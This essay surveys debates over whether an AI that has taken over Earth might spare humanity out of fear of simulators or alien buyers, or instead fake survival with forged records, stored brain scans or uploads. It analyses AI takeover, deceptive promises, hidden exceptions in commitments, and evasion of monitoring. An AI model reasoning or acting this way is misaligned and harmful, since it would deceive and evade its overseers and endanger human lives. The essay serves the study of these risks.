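# Could an AI fake having spared its creators?

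## What could be faked, and who would be deceived

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Writers on AI risk often imagine one capable enough to take control of Earth, and many expect it to kill everyone, either because people might interfere with it or because it has other uses for the planet. Fewer argue that such an AI might leave humanity alive. Even with no fondness for people, it might spare them because it could not rule out that somebody outside its control would reward it for doing so, or penalise it for killing them. But if the reward is its only motive, the AI also has reason to look for an easier way to get it. It might forge a history in which its creators lived on happily, keep their genomes and brain scans in a vault, or run imitations of them as software.

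The usual illustration is an AI that wants the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible. To such an AI, humans are just atoms on a useful planet. It would still accept a good bargain, and sparing humans would take only a small share of what a spacefaring AI could own. Alexey Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, which is addressed to the AI itself, suggests that it spend a millionth of its resources on behaving benevolently. He estimates that for an AI in command of a galaxy, this would be the energy of 100,000 stars. Spending it would be worthwhile if it raised the AI's own chance of survival by more than one in a million, and Turchin offers around forty arguments that it would. He concedes that most of them resemble Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward is supposed to settle what one does, and that an AI could adopt a rule of ignoring all such offers.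 He replies that some of the chances are not tiny, and puts the probability that the AI is living in a simulation above one half.

### Three audiences

The outside party might be a simulator, a distant trading partner or an alien civilisation. They differ most in what they can see.

A simulator runs a model of a world so detailed that the minds inside it take it for real. In his simulation argument, which gave the idea its modern form in 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can build such models of their ancestors, almost all of those that could build them choose not to, or we are almost certainly living in one. Bostrom points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that the argument doesn't establish which of the three is true, so a person can accept it and still deny being in a simulation.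 An AI about to seize power could apply the same reasoning to itself, because a copy of it inside somebody's test would see exactly what it sees, a planet full of humans who can no longer stop it.

Rolf Nelson, an early writer on the subject, tried to use this doubt to humanity's advantage. As Turchin retells it, Nelson promised publicly that if humans ever built a friendly AI, it would recreate the rogue AI that might have arisen in its place, run it in a simulated world, and switch it off if it destroyed the humans there. A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not be sure it wasn't the simulated one. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson noted that Elga, a philosopher, had already worked out a version of the problem with a human in the AI's place. Elga's villain, Dr. Evil, learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders.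 Since Dr. Evil cannot tell whether he is the duplicate, Elga concludes that he should surrender, though Elga admits he is "not entirely comfortable" with the result.

Simulators can see everything in the simulated world, so they would see the AI doctor an archive. They can probably inspect the AI itself too. In David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), a future human civilisation runs the simulations. It watches what the AI does to people and, with the help of its own superintelligent advisers, examines whether the AI has really bound itself and its successors never to harm people.

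In this relationship the simulator tries to deceive the AI, and it may fail. In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), Nelson passed on a correspondent's worry that an AI might run larger and larger calculations to find out whether its universe was short of computing power, and that the simulators might be unable either to deter this or to fake the answers. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that reality, unlike most test environments, contains far more computing resources than it takes to run the AI and enough detail to explain how the AI came to exist. Matolcsi's answer is to have the simulators reward only an AI that commits itself to leaving humans alone before it becomes clever enough to test its surroundings, and treat an early attempt at testing as a failure.

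Even an AI that believed in simulators might doubt that they cared about humans. Nate Soares, a prominent critic of these arguments, grants that some copies of him exist in simulations but sees no reason why the people running them would reward a paperclip-making AI for being nice. Matolcsi replies that the people with the most reason to simulate Earth on the brink of an AI takeover are Earth's descendants, and that some of them would be human or friendly to humans. I think this gives the AI reason to suspect that its simulators have a stake in what it does, but much less reason to think it knows what they want.

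An acausal partner, by contrast, cannot communicate with the AI. In acausal trade, each party acts on a prediction of what the other would do. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, for example, history splits into branches, and in some of them humans may have built an AI that shares their values. Those humans could use part of their wealth to make paperclips, on condition that the paperclip-making AI in a branch where humans failed to do this is the sort that spares the humans there. The humans predict what the AI would do, and the AI predicts what they would reward. Each has a reason to keep its side of the trade because the other's conduct depends on predicting that it would.

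Such a partner cannot see the AI's world. It can only predict the AI's policy, meaning what the AI would do in each situation it might face, and even that may be hard to predict. Soares objects that the survivors would struggle to work out what had killed their counterparts in other branches, since one branch might end in paperclips and another in giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi answers that simulators don't have this problem, because they have the AI in front of them. He also regards his own scheme and acausal trade as basically the same bargain. The same humans could do both, simulating some AIs and only reasoning about others.

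Alien observers live in the AI's own universe. Suppose astronomers eighty light years away have been picking up Earth's radio broadcasts, which change abruptly after the takeover. Before dealing with the AI, they might want to know what happened to the broadcasters. Turchin thinks even the possibility of such an observer gives an AI some reason to behave well. Aliens have only the evidence that reaches them, such as old light, radio signals, whatever their probes bring back, and any archives or people the AI lets them inspect. This evidence arrives late, and after the takeover the AI controls much of it.

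### Origins of the debate

Nelson made his proposal in 2007 on SL4, an early online forum about superintelligence. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) named the idea "anthropic capture". *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary, lists it among the ways of limiting what an AI can do. In December 2014, Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* set out a related fallback for anyone unable to give an AI the right values, and the Future of Humanity Institute presented it as a creative use of acausal trade. Turchin's message followed in 2017, and he revised it in 2021. Soares published his rebuttal, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, in 2022. In 2023, James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller wrote an open letter asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity, arguing partly that aliens might trust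 it more if it did. Matolcsi replied to Soares with a proposal in 2024.

### The cheaper offerings

Genuine survival means that the people alive at the takeover, and their descendants, go on living freely. An AI that wanted the reward could offer several substitutes.

| Offering | What the AI keeps or makes | What happens to the original people |
|---|---|---|
| Forged record | False evidence that it spared its creators and treated them well | They die |
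| Stored copy | Genomes, brain scans or other data, which it neither runs nor revives | They die, though someone might later rebuild them |
| Simulated people | Humans, or imitations of humans, running as software | Their bodies die; some may continue as scans of their own brains |
| Recreated people | New biological humans | They die before the new population begins |
| Small living remnant | A few of the original humans and their descendants | Most die |

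One kind of substitute can become another. A stored copy becomes a simulated person when somebody runs it, and a genome bank can become a recreated population. An AI could therefore kill everyone, keep the data, and put off the more resource-intensive step of running or recreating people until it met someone who would reward it for doing so. A substitute may also begin without any intent to deceive. In *Things that could go wrong*, Nelson considered an AI that destroys the world before it has thought about simulations, then changes its mind and makes a new world for humans to live in. He called this a "partial win". Matolcsi would also give some reward for running uploads or keeping a free remnant, though less than for leaving the population unharmed.

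Whether a substitute is worth the trouble depends on how much it saves and how far it lowers the chance of payment. Let *R* be the value of the reward to the AI, *c* the cost of genuine survival and *f* the cost of the substitute. Let *p* be the chance that the AI collects the reward after genuine survival, and *q* the chance that it collects after offering the substitute. The AI does better with the substitute when

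(*p* − *q*) × *R* < *c* − *f*.

Suppose the reward is worth ten times the resources needed to actually spare the creators, and the substitute requires almost none. Then the substitute is the better choice only if it lowers the chance of reward by less than ten percentage points. If the reward is worth a thousand times those resources, the margin shrinks to a tenth of a percentage point. These arguments have force because sparing people takes so few resources, but that also means the AI has little to gain from a risky fake. If the audience is just as willing to reward the substitute, however, *p* equals *q*, and the AI should choose whichever option uses fewer resources, however small the saving.

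### Deception and open substitution

An AI that killed people could practise deception by claiming to have spared them, or open substitution by offering a copy as a copy. A forged record is deceptive by definition, but the other offerings can serve either purpose. For example, an AI might introduce recreated people to alien visitors as the descendants of survivors, or it might explain that it killed the first population and grew this one from stored genomes. If it lied, the recreated people might well believe the false history too.

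Much of the debate concerns an AI that openly substitutes a lesser outcome for sparing people. Turchin's requests to the AI include a section on preserving human data and another headed "Kill us in reversible way", which openly asks for less than being spared. Soares has raised the possibility that an AI might store human minds for sale. A buyer who wants a stored mind and receives one has not been deceived, so better lie detection would not help the people whose minds were stored, and what happens to them would depend on what the buyer wants.

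An AI that fakes kindness but really does let people live on in freedom has faked only its motive. Turchin asks the AI to "emulate" a benevolent AI and does not require it to care about anyone. Nelson's and Matolcsi's schemes likewise assume an AI that spares people for gain.

There are fifteen pairings of the three audiences with the five offerings. For each, the questions are whether the audience could tell the offering from genuine survival and, if it could, whether it would reward the AI anyway. The answers may differ between audiences, but the AI cannot know which of them exist, if any do, and it has only one human population to spare or kill.

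## The view that a stored copy would be enough

Nate Soares argues that the trades meant to save humanity amount to a kind of deal that a stored copy might satisfy. He doesn't claim that this would be good for the people in storage.

### Sale to local aliens

Soares set out this view while arguing with David Matolcsi in the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. In Matolcsi's proposal, simulators secretly watch how an AI treats people and then pay it. Soares objected that the simulators don't need to hide. Suppose they pay an AI two stars for having given one star to the people who built it. The AI ends up one star ahead, the people have one star, and the simulators are two stars poorer. The simulators could get the same result without building a convincing fake world if they introduced themselves, bought the people from the AI for one star, and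 gave the people another.

The second arrangement, which Soares calls "sale to local aliens", is an ordinary sale between an AI and aliens in its own universe. Matolcsi's simulators want to see people living freely while they watch, but in a sale the AI only needs to have something to hand over when the buyer arrives, even if its makers died a million years earlier. Soares supposes that AIs able to foresee such buyers would save copies of their makers.

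Matolcsi persuaded Soares that he was wrong on one point. Soares had claimed that simulators would struggle to tell which doomed civilisations had really existed from the many more that might have, and so would spread their resources too thinly to matter. But simulators could, for example, watch for intelligent life evolving in their own territory and step in when it was about to launch an unfriendly AI. Soares kept his main point, because simulators who do this are local aliens.

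Soares doesn't find the prospect comforting, because he thinks many parties might bid for a copy of humanity and few of them would be friendly to it. Some aliens might buy humans under something like an insurance contract, because they would want others to do the same for them, and Soares accepts that their share is not negligible. But people who say they would rescue aliens killed by a rogue AI don't usually add "provided those aliens would have rescued us". To Soares, this suggests that such purchases would depend more on the buyer's whims than on any binding agreement. He therefore expects any future that humans get this way to be weird rather than nice.

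In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares calls it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, and he says humanity might end up in an alien zoo, but he still counts what happens first as death. A commenter on the same post, when estimating how likely an AI takeover is to kill nearly everyone, doesn't count cases in which the AI freezes everyone's brains and revives them later. Even if the two agreed about what happened, they could disagree about whether the AI had killed anyone.

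### Scan now, revive later

Soares's post lists several reasons an AI would have to get rid of people even if it felt nothing for them. It could burn living things for energy. If it enclosed the Sun to capture its output, the Earth would freeze. And people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a rival. None of these reasons applies to a stored copy, because a brain scan needs no sunlight and can't build anything while nobody is running it.

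Leaving people alive could also slow the AI down. In the discussion of Matolcsi's proposal, one commenter suggested that an AI might do some quick brain scans and revive humanity a few years later, but would be unlikely to leave the present population alive. If it did, it wouldn't be free to turn the planet into an ideal base for colonising the universe, and the commenter thought it could lose a substantial part of the future as a result. Another participant said that sparing people would set the AI back mostly in the period before it becomes very intelligent. The participant added that killing and scanning people would avoid much of this setback, but that people obviously don't want that.

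Matolcsi thinks the AI would lose little by delaying. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of waiting puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Even allowing for the chance that rival aliens claim territory in the meantime, he estimates that the AI would lose no more than a hundred-millionth of what it could otherwise have by waiting a year. The AI might reduce this loss by building its first factories on Mars. A critic commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI down by about a month, and that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources.

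A similar disagreement concerns the danger of leaving people alive. Soares says it would be easier to take humans apart than to watch them well enough to stop them from building a rival. Another commenter on his post replies that even several superintelligent guards per person would use few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

If the critics are right, sparing people takes very few resources. Storing them as files takes even fewer, so these arguments give an AI no reason to spare people rather than store them if a buyer would give just as much for the files.

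### Pleas for a reversible death

Chakrabarti (2025) concedes something to this view in a revision of James Miller and his co-authors' open letter to a future superintelligence. In the revised letter, Chakrabarti asks the AI to spare humanity and the living world that supports it, or, if it is determined not to, at least to make sure it has the technical ability to put the Earth back as it was.

This view requires more than stored human data. To restore the Earth, an AI would need records of many other species and a way to make them live together again. It would also have to know that its methods worked. For example, freezing a brain without knowing how to revive it may preserve a person or only some tissue.

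If an AI has to kill humanity, Turchin recommends that it freeze people's brains, or at least scan them and keep the contents almost forever, so that it can reconstruct the people when its situation changes. He expects matter and computation to be easier to obtain in the remote future, and thinks the AI may discover new uses for humans by then. He also asks it to delay the killing as long as possible and make it painless.

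Elsewhere in the message, Turchin tries to give an AI a reason to keep him alive. He claims to know a secret that would help most AIs achieve their goals, and says he will reveal it only if he is alive in a world created by a benevolent AI. He says the only way to learn it is to scan his brain, run the emulation and ask. An AI that believed him would have a good reason to scan him, but not much reason to leave him in his own body.

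### What the copies hold

A human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to record, so the sequence fits in 750 megabytes. Genomes for 8 billion people would take up about 6 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Turchin says that several milligrams of advanced computing material could store exabytes of data about humans, though he gives no source for this. If a milligram holds one exabyte, everybody's genome would fit in about 6 milligrams of material, which is less than the weight of a grain of rice.

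At best, an AI could use a genome to make a new person who resembled the original as closely as an identical twin does. This person would remember nothing of the original's life and would speak whatever language they grew up hearing. A genome doesn't contain culture either. The AI would already have a lot of human culture, though only the recorded parts, because people train AIs partly on human stories and art, as Chakrabarti points out.

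A brain scan might preserve memories if it captured whatever in the brain encodes them. It isn't clear how much detail this would take, so any figure for the size of a scan is an assumption. Suppose it is a zettabyte, or a thousand exabytes, which is more than a trillion times the size of a genome. At an exabyte per milligram, storing one person's scan would take a gram of material, and storing scans of 8 billion people would take 8,000 tonnes.

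Frozen brains would be bulkier. They weigh about 1.4 kilograms each, so 8 billion would come to roughly 11 million tonnes, not counting the containers, and the AI would have to keep them cold. But it could scan the tissue later with better instruments, so it wouldn't have to decide straight away which details mattered.

For comparison, Turchin estimates that a living person in a space habitat would need at least 10 tonnes of material, and that a habitat for all of humanity would weigh about 100 billion tonnes.

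| What the AI keeps | What it might get back | Material for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Genomes | New people with the same genes and no memories of the originals' lives | About 6 milligrams |
| Brain scans, at a zettabyte each | Perhaps people with their memories, as software or in new bodies | About 8,000 tonnes |
| Frozen brains | Tissue to scan or revive later | About 11 million tonnes |
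| Living people in a space habitat | Nothing to get back, since nobody has died | About 100 billion tonnes |

The exact size of a scan hardly affects the comparison, because a scan would have to be ten million times larger than a zettabyte before storing a person took as much material as housing them.

But Turchin calculated the weight of the habitat to show how little material an AI would need to keep people *alive*. Even 100 billion tonnes is only a sixty-billionth of the Earth's mass, and the difference between that and 8,000 tonnes would hardly matter to an AI with a whole planet to use. Storage mainly saves time and effort, because the AI can start taking the Earth apart as soon as it has finished scanning.

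Scanning everyone could be the hard part. The AI would have to reach 8 billion people while their brains were still intact, perhaps during a fight for control of the planet. Matolcsi thinks a takeover might involve weapons of mass destruction, which would leave many brains too damaged to scan. An AI in a hurry might scan only a few thousand people, and a buyer curious about the species might accept that. The argument for storage therefore gives the AI a reason to keep some record of humanity, but doesn't guarantee that any particular person would be included.

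### Keeping the option open

Storing a copy appeals to an AI that doesn't yet know what it will want or whom it will meet. Keeping something in case it becomes useful has what economists call option value. Turchin uses this idea to argue for sparing people. He says extermination is irreversible, whereas an AI that leaves people alone can always kill them later if it finds a good reason. He also recommends preserving all the information on Earth, because the AI can't know which parts it will need to survive.

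This is a strong argument against destroying humanity and keeping nothing, but it is much weaker if the AI keeps good scans. With scans, the AI can still study people, sell them, run them as software or try to rebuild them. It loses whatever the scans missed and the chance to make a deal with anyone who wanted people left alone. An AI that spares people can still replace them with scans later, but once it has done so, it can't undo their deaths. Sparing people therefore keeps more options open, and the AI has to decide whether the extra options are worth the delay.

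Keeping the archive is an easier decision. Suppose a buyer might one day offer a planet's worth of matter for it. By mass alone, storing 8,000 tonnes of scans would be worthwhile if the chance of meeting such a buyer were better than about one in 750 quadrillion. An AI might refuse on principle to act on chances that small, as it might refuse Pascal's wager. But even if it required a chance a trillion times higher, the threshold for keeping the archive would be about one in 750,000.

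Chakrabarti questions whether killing people and bringing them back would save resources. Resurrection would probably take a lot of them, so preserving the living world might take fewer than destroying and restoring it. That depends on whether the AI ever has to do the restoring. It wouldn't have to if nobody came, or if it sold the archive as it stands and left any revival to the buyer.

### Buyers an archive would not satisfy

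An archive suits a customer who arrives late and wants information, and the AI could itself be such a customer. It might want to study its own origins, which could help it predict what aliens are like. It wouldn't need living humans for this, though people have sometimes hoped that a superintelligence would keep them for that reason. Records and scans would contain much of the evidence, and the AI could run simulations to get more. If it did want live subjects, a single generation might teach it enough, and its interest in them wouldn't ensure that they lived long or well.

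Somebody who wanted new ideas from humanity would need more than stored scans of people. Chakrabarti argues that a few people among billions produce insights unlike anything that came before, and that the rest sustain the civilisation that makes this possible. Scans can't do either until somebody runs them, and even then a few thousand people on a server might not amount to a civilisation.

Chakrabarti also warns that resurrected humans would be much less inclined to trust the AI. This matters if the AI needs their help, for example to vouch for it to visitors. A buyer might also want to know what the people in the archive thought of the AI that put them there. But an AI that only wants to sell them doesn't need their trust or consent.

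A party that rewards an AI for letting people go on with their lives would have little reason to reward it for storing copies of them. Even the smaller reward that Matolcsi proposes for uploads depends on the AI running them, and he mentions none for scans that it only stores. A person rebuilt from a scan might not be the same person, and even a perfect revival couldn't undo the interruption to their life.

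An AI with an archive can also wait until it knows who else is out there, and delete the files if it finds nobody. Matolcsi's demand for an early commitment rules this out, which helps explain why he still wanted to run simulations after Soares had reduced the arrangement to a sale. An AI that found no friendly aliens within reach would have no one to sell the archive to, but it might still be in a simulation.

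By the time buyers who care about humans meet the AI, the people are dead, and buying the archive may be the only way left to help them. But if AIs can predict that such buyers will pay as much for a copy as for a living population, those AIs have a reason to kill people and store them. The AI can also duplicate the files, so a buyer couldn't be sure that it hadn't kept another copy to sell. Anyone who wants AIs to spare people has to offer more for living people than for a copy, and keep to that even when a copy is all that remains.

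## The view that simulators would pay only for living people

Simulators would have no reason to reward an AI for storing a copy of humanity, because everybody in the simulated world is already data on their machines, and they could copy or rerun those people without asking the AI. But they have no influence over an AI that has real people in its power, and David Matolcsi's proposal is meant to give them some. If simulators reward the AIs that spare simulated people, every AI that can't tell whether its world is real has a reason to spare the people it finds there.

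### How the scheme would work

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* starts from a future in which humanity has built a superintelligence that shares humanity's values and has settled a large part of the universe. These future humans spend a small fraction of their wealth on simulating societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations only have to convince an AI that is just clever enough to seize power and hasn't yet built anything much cleverer than itself. Matolcsi expects software simulations to be convincing enough. If they weren't, the simulators could surround real planets with shells of fake stars and let life evolve there until it built an AI.

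When an AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does next. Matolcsi wants it to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave people unharmed. Then, before it becomes much more intelligent or learns much more about the world, he wants it to rewrite its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm people. People must be able to live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and the AI may interfere only as much as it must to stop them from wiping themselves out.

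The simulators ask their own superintelligences whether the change will last, so they don't have to wait a billion years to see whether the AI keeps its word. If the answer is yes, they reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in their own universe. It can use the planets however it likes, as long as it doesn't torture sentient beings. If the AI harms people, or starts testing whether its world is real before it has bound itself, the simulators stop it. It then gets at most a server to run on, which Matolcsi would grant for ethical reasons.

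An AI in base reality that spares people gets no planets, because it has no simulators to reward it, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks it is to be in a simulation. In the comments, Matolcsi gives an example in which half of all civilisations succeed in making an AI that shares their values, and each of these runs two simulations of a takeover. There are then two simulated civilisations that lose control for every real one, so an AI that has just taken over should put its chance of being in a simulation at two thirds. Details such as the strength of gravity or the name of its maker don't change this, since the AI can't know whether they are more common in real worlds or simulated ones.

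If success is rarer, the simulators have to run more simulations. Where only one civilisation in a thousand succeeds, it would take 999 simulations per success to bring the AI's chance of being in a simulation up to one half. Matolcsi suggests some ways to raise the AI's estimate of that chance without running as many simulations. The simulators could portray humans as less competent than the real ones were, so that the AI suspects that better-organised humans exist outside. They could give the simulated world a much smaller universe, which would suggest that the simulators had resources to spare. They could even tamper with the AI's reasoning about humanity's chances, though he isn't sure that this would be ethical.

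### Why a forged record would fail

If a simulated AI kills everyone with a virus and then fills an archive with footage of contented crowds, the simulators' computer has to calculate both what the virus does to each person and every step of making the footage. The simulators' data therefore includes the killing and the forgery as well as the archive.

Some of the victims might also be able to report what the AI did. Matolcsi doesn't want to create conscious people merely to put them through a takeover, so he would prefer simulated humans who have no experiences, or volunteers from outside the simulation who play the humans. If the AI forged happy later lives for its makers, it could be showing the forgery to volunteers it thought it had killed.

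The version with real planets is less secure because the simulators would rely on tiny robots to monitor events, and an AI might conceivably hide something from them. But the AI would have to suspect that the robots were there and outwit a civilisation far more advanced than itself.

Even complete data about the simulated world covers only what has happened so far. The simulators are rewarding the AI for a billion years of good conduct after watching it for a short time, so it would do better to fake a promise to behave well than to fake what it has already done. It might write itself a rule against harming people and hide an exception that applies once it is sure nobody is watching. To catch this, the simulators would have to understand the AI well enough to know how its successors would behave.

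*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why people today couldn't check whether an AI would keep a promise. It compares them to customers who can't tell a working car from a broken one. A dealer who can tell which customers are mechanics has reason to be honest with them and to cheat everyone else. A young AI that says it has bound itself to a promise may be lying, or it may be wrong about what it will want when it is more intelligent, and humans don't understand its thinking well enough to find out. Any tools it offered them for checking could be part of the deception.

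Two superintelligences that could read each other's minds would both be in the mechanic's position. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a simple version of this that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied in 2014, using programs that could read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if written in different programming languages.

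Matolcsi's simulators would have the AI's complete code and memory, and could run copies of it to see how it developed. He leaves the checking to these superintelligences, so an argument that people can't safely bargain with a young AI counts in favour of his arrangement.

Nobody carries out the check in base reality, so a false promise would work there. But an AI can exploit this only if it knows it is in base reality. Turchin says that an AI which suspects it is in a simulation testing its benevolence has to behave as if an invisible peer always controlled it. For Matolcsi's purposes, this behavior has to include what the AI does to its own code.

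### What the simulators would pay

Matolcsi lists what he would pay if he were running the simulations, so that an AI reading his post could get an idea of what simulators might want.

| What the AI does | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Leaves everyone alone | 10 planets |
| Kills some people during the takeover | 10 planets, less a deduction in proportion to the deaths |
| Leaves some human population alive in freedom | 2 planets |
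| Kills everyone physically but runs their uploads | 2 planets, if the uploads have experiences like those of physical people |
| Leaves everyone alone and makes welcome improvements to Earth | 20 planets |

He calls ten "obviously a made-up number" and expects the simulators to work out better figures, but the order of the offers reflects what he wants. Part of him thinks that humanity should fill the universe with as much good as possible, and sees no point in trading several planets for one. The rest of him doesn't want his friends and their children to die. This more conservative part is making the offer, and it wants people to stay physically alive, have children and go on improving the world themselves.

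The ten extra planets are for changes that the simulators approve of and the inhabitants don't really mind. Matolcsi mentions ending animal suffering in a way that doesn't bother people too much, and uploading people who consent into a simulated afterlife. He would judge such changes cautiously, largely by what people alive in 2024 would have accepted.

Taken literally, the terms stop penalising the AI for further deaths once it has killed 80 per cent of the population, as long as some people survive in freedom. If ten planets cover 8 billion people, the AI loses one planet for each 800 million deaths, but Matolcsi would still pay two planets for a free remnant. The AI could also get those two planets by uploading everyone, without having to find the remnant somewhere to live. To protect the last fifth of humanity, simulators would have to keep deducting for every death or pay less for uploads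 than for a remnant.

The deduction also matters little during the takeover, when the AI may be racing humans or other AIs for control of the universe. Losing a few planets is minor compared with even a slightly better chance of winning. Matolcsi thinks an AI following his argument wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but might well bomb the United States if this improved its chance.

### Living people against uploads

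Matolcsi doesn't compare these offers from the AI's side, but his figures make it easy to do. Let *q* be the AI's chance of being in a simulation whose owners pay on his terms, and suppose for now that the only alternative is base reality. Let *D* be what it would cost the AI, in planets, to leave people on Earth in base reality. Giving up a simulated Earth costs it nothing that it values. On average, leaving people alone then gains it

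10*q* − *D*(1 − *q*) planets.

Running uploads gains it 2*q* planets, at almost no cost. The AI does better by leaving people alone when 8*q* is greater than *D*(1 − *q*), which is the same as

*q*/(1 − *q*) > *D*/8.

If the Earth is all the AI gives up by leaving people alone, *D* is 1, and it should leave them alone whenever *q* is above one ninth. An AI that put *q* at two thirds would expect to gain about 6.3 planets by leaving people alone and 1.3 by uploading them. If it had to give up ten planets to leave people alone, *q* would have to exceed 56 per cent. If it had to give up 1,000, *q* would have to exceed about 99.2 per cent, and an AI that put *q* at two thirds would upload everyone.

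If simulators offered nothing for uploads, the threshold would drop only slightly, from one ninth to one eleventh when *D* is 1, and from 99.2 to 99.0 per cent when *D* is 1,000. But it would change the fate of people whose AI has already decided against leaving them alone. Without the offer of two planets for running their uploads, that AI would have no reason to keep them at all.

The AI also has to judge whether the simulators would keep their side of the deal. Critics in the comments on Matolcsi's post doubt that people today can bind people in the far future, who will no longer fear an AI takeover and may have other uses for their planets. One compares his pledge to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replies that an adult probably would honour a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his wealth that way. The critic answers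 that adults can easily give up a small sum because they run out of good uses for money, but that utilitarians with galaxies to fill would never run out of good uses for their resources.

Another commenter thinks that a young AI with no idea who is right would put the chance of payment at one half and still take the deal. An AI that thinks it has a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation, and expects all simulators to pay, should leave people alone if this means giving up fewer than 16 planets. If it expects only half of them to pay, the limit falls to eight. In both cases, it should leave people alone if this means giving up only one planet.

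After the discussion, Matolcsi weakened his commitment. He promised that if humanity wins and he lives to see it, he will remember how frightening the earlier period was, argue for the scheme, and spend a significant part of his own resources on it, unless a new objection turns up.

### The price of delay

One planet is probably far too low a figure for *D*. Sparing people may also slow the AI down, and by Ord's figure it loses three galaxies for each year of delay. If each galaxy has 100 billion planets, the AI loses 300 billion planets a year, or about 9,500 a second, so a reward of ten planets would make up for about a millisecond of delay.

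A delay this long favours scanning, which avoids most of the wait and still earns the AI two planets if it is in a simulation and runs the uploads. The AI would accept a year's delay to keep people alive for a fixed reward of ten planets only if it put its chance of being in base reality below about one in 40 billion.

Matolcsi therefore proposes that the payment should rise with what the AI loses by the delay. The simulators would examine the AI, find out how much it expected to lose, and promise it significantly more. If they paid ten times the loss for living people and twice the loss for uploads, the AI would again leave people alone whenever *q* was above one ninth, however large the loss was. The payment for uploads would have to stay well below the payment for living people, because if uploads earned nine times the loss, the threshold would rise to one half.

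He thinks humanity could provide the resources for this. He believes enough people care about their families to raise a ten-millionth of humanity's resources, ten times his upper estimate of the loss from a year's delay. If everyone now alive received an equal share of the universe, 80 people could cover that loss. More people would have to contribute to give the AI a profit and to allow for the chance that humanity never wins.

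How much the AI minds waiting depends on its goals. It may not care about losing a few stars at the edge of the universe. Or it may need years to make sure of its own successors before it launches probes that it can't call back, in which case it loses little by leaving people alive during those years. But a commenter who broadly agrees with Matolcsi points out that an AI might simply prefer to have things sooner. The same commenter expects sparing people to set the AI back most during the takeover and just after it, especially if several AIs are competing, and thinks that changing an AI's behaviour then would take much more than a ten-millionth of humanity's resources.

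### Sparing people now and killing them later

An AI that couldn't fool the simulators might leave people alone while it was unsure whether it was in a simulation. Once it had become far more intelligent, it could find out whether anyone was watching and kill the population if nobody was. A commenter on Matolcsi's post describes a plan of this kind, in which the AI waits until it can run powerful simulations of its own and work out whether the trade is worthwhile.

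The AI would avoid only part of the burden this way. It would still have to put up with living people during its early growth, when they are most in the way. Later it would mainly gain the sunlight that falls on the Earth, about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. But by then it would have lost its reason for sparing anyone, so even that small gain would be enough reason not to spare them.

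Matolcsi's demand for an early commitment is meant to counter this plan. He counts it as cheating if the AI builds successors clever enough to see through the simulation before it has bound itself. Large-scale space colonisation before then also counts as cheating, because the simulators would have to simulate a much bigger world to keep up the illusion. He also forbids experiments that seem designed to use up the simulators' computing power.

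Once it is bound, the AI may do all of these things. As it spreads from star to star, it will find it harder to believe that anyone would bother to simulate so much, and it may become almost certain that it is in base reality. Matolcsi still expects the people on Earth to be safe, because the rule against harming them no longer depends on what the AI believes about simulators.

For this to work, the AI has to keep following the rule even once it would never choose it again. *If Anyone Builds It* doubts that a weaker AI can bind a stronger one, even if the weaker one sincerely wants to. Most adults don't feel obliged to keep promises they made at age four, and an AI that has become a superintelligence may likewise decide that its early commitment was foolish.

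Matolcsi accepts in a footnote that lasting self-modification might not be easy, because the AI would basically have to solve the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI the goals one intends it to have. His rule allows the AI as much time as it needs, and he thinks it would lose little by this, since it should solve the problem before building smarter successors anyway. But its makers have just failed at the same task, and the AI has to succeed without first becoming much more intelligent than it was when it overthrew them. If it can't, it may be unable to meet the simulators' terms, however much it wants the planets.

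Simulators can refuse to pay for a badly made commitment, which gives the AI a reason to commit carefully. In base reality, nobody would notice a flaw in the commitment. People there might live undisturbed for centuries under a rule that the AI believed to be permanent, until one of its successors found a way around it.

### Simulators with other aims

Simulators other than friendly humans might also simulate a takeover. *Our Reality* proposes that a paperclip maximiser is simulating Earth to find out what kinds of superintelligence living species tend to produce, since it may have to compete with them as it expands. It would run a great many such worlds and leave out most of the detail to save computing power. Such a simulator would have no obvious reason to reward an AI for sparing people, and it would learn more by letting the AI act as it would without the reward.

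Matolcsi admits that the AI might think of so many possible simulators that it would give up trying to please any of them. He finds this unlikely because he doubts that many of the others are as plausible as a successful humanity. A commenter suggested that, by the same reasoning, humans should be nicer to crows in case the descendants of crows were running the simulation. Matolcsi answered that no crow 50 million years ago had worried about losing to the primates and wished for such a scheme. By contrast, some of the humans who simulate AI takeovers might have lived through the danger themselves.

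Another commenter argues that the AI could also run rival simulations. After wiping out humanity, it could simulate many young AIs in the position it was once in and let them pursue their goals undisturbed. If AIs win far more often than humans do, their simulations could easily outnumber the humans' simulations. A young AI would then conclude that it was probably in a simulation run by an AI.

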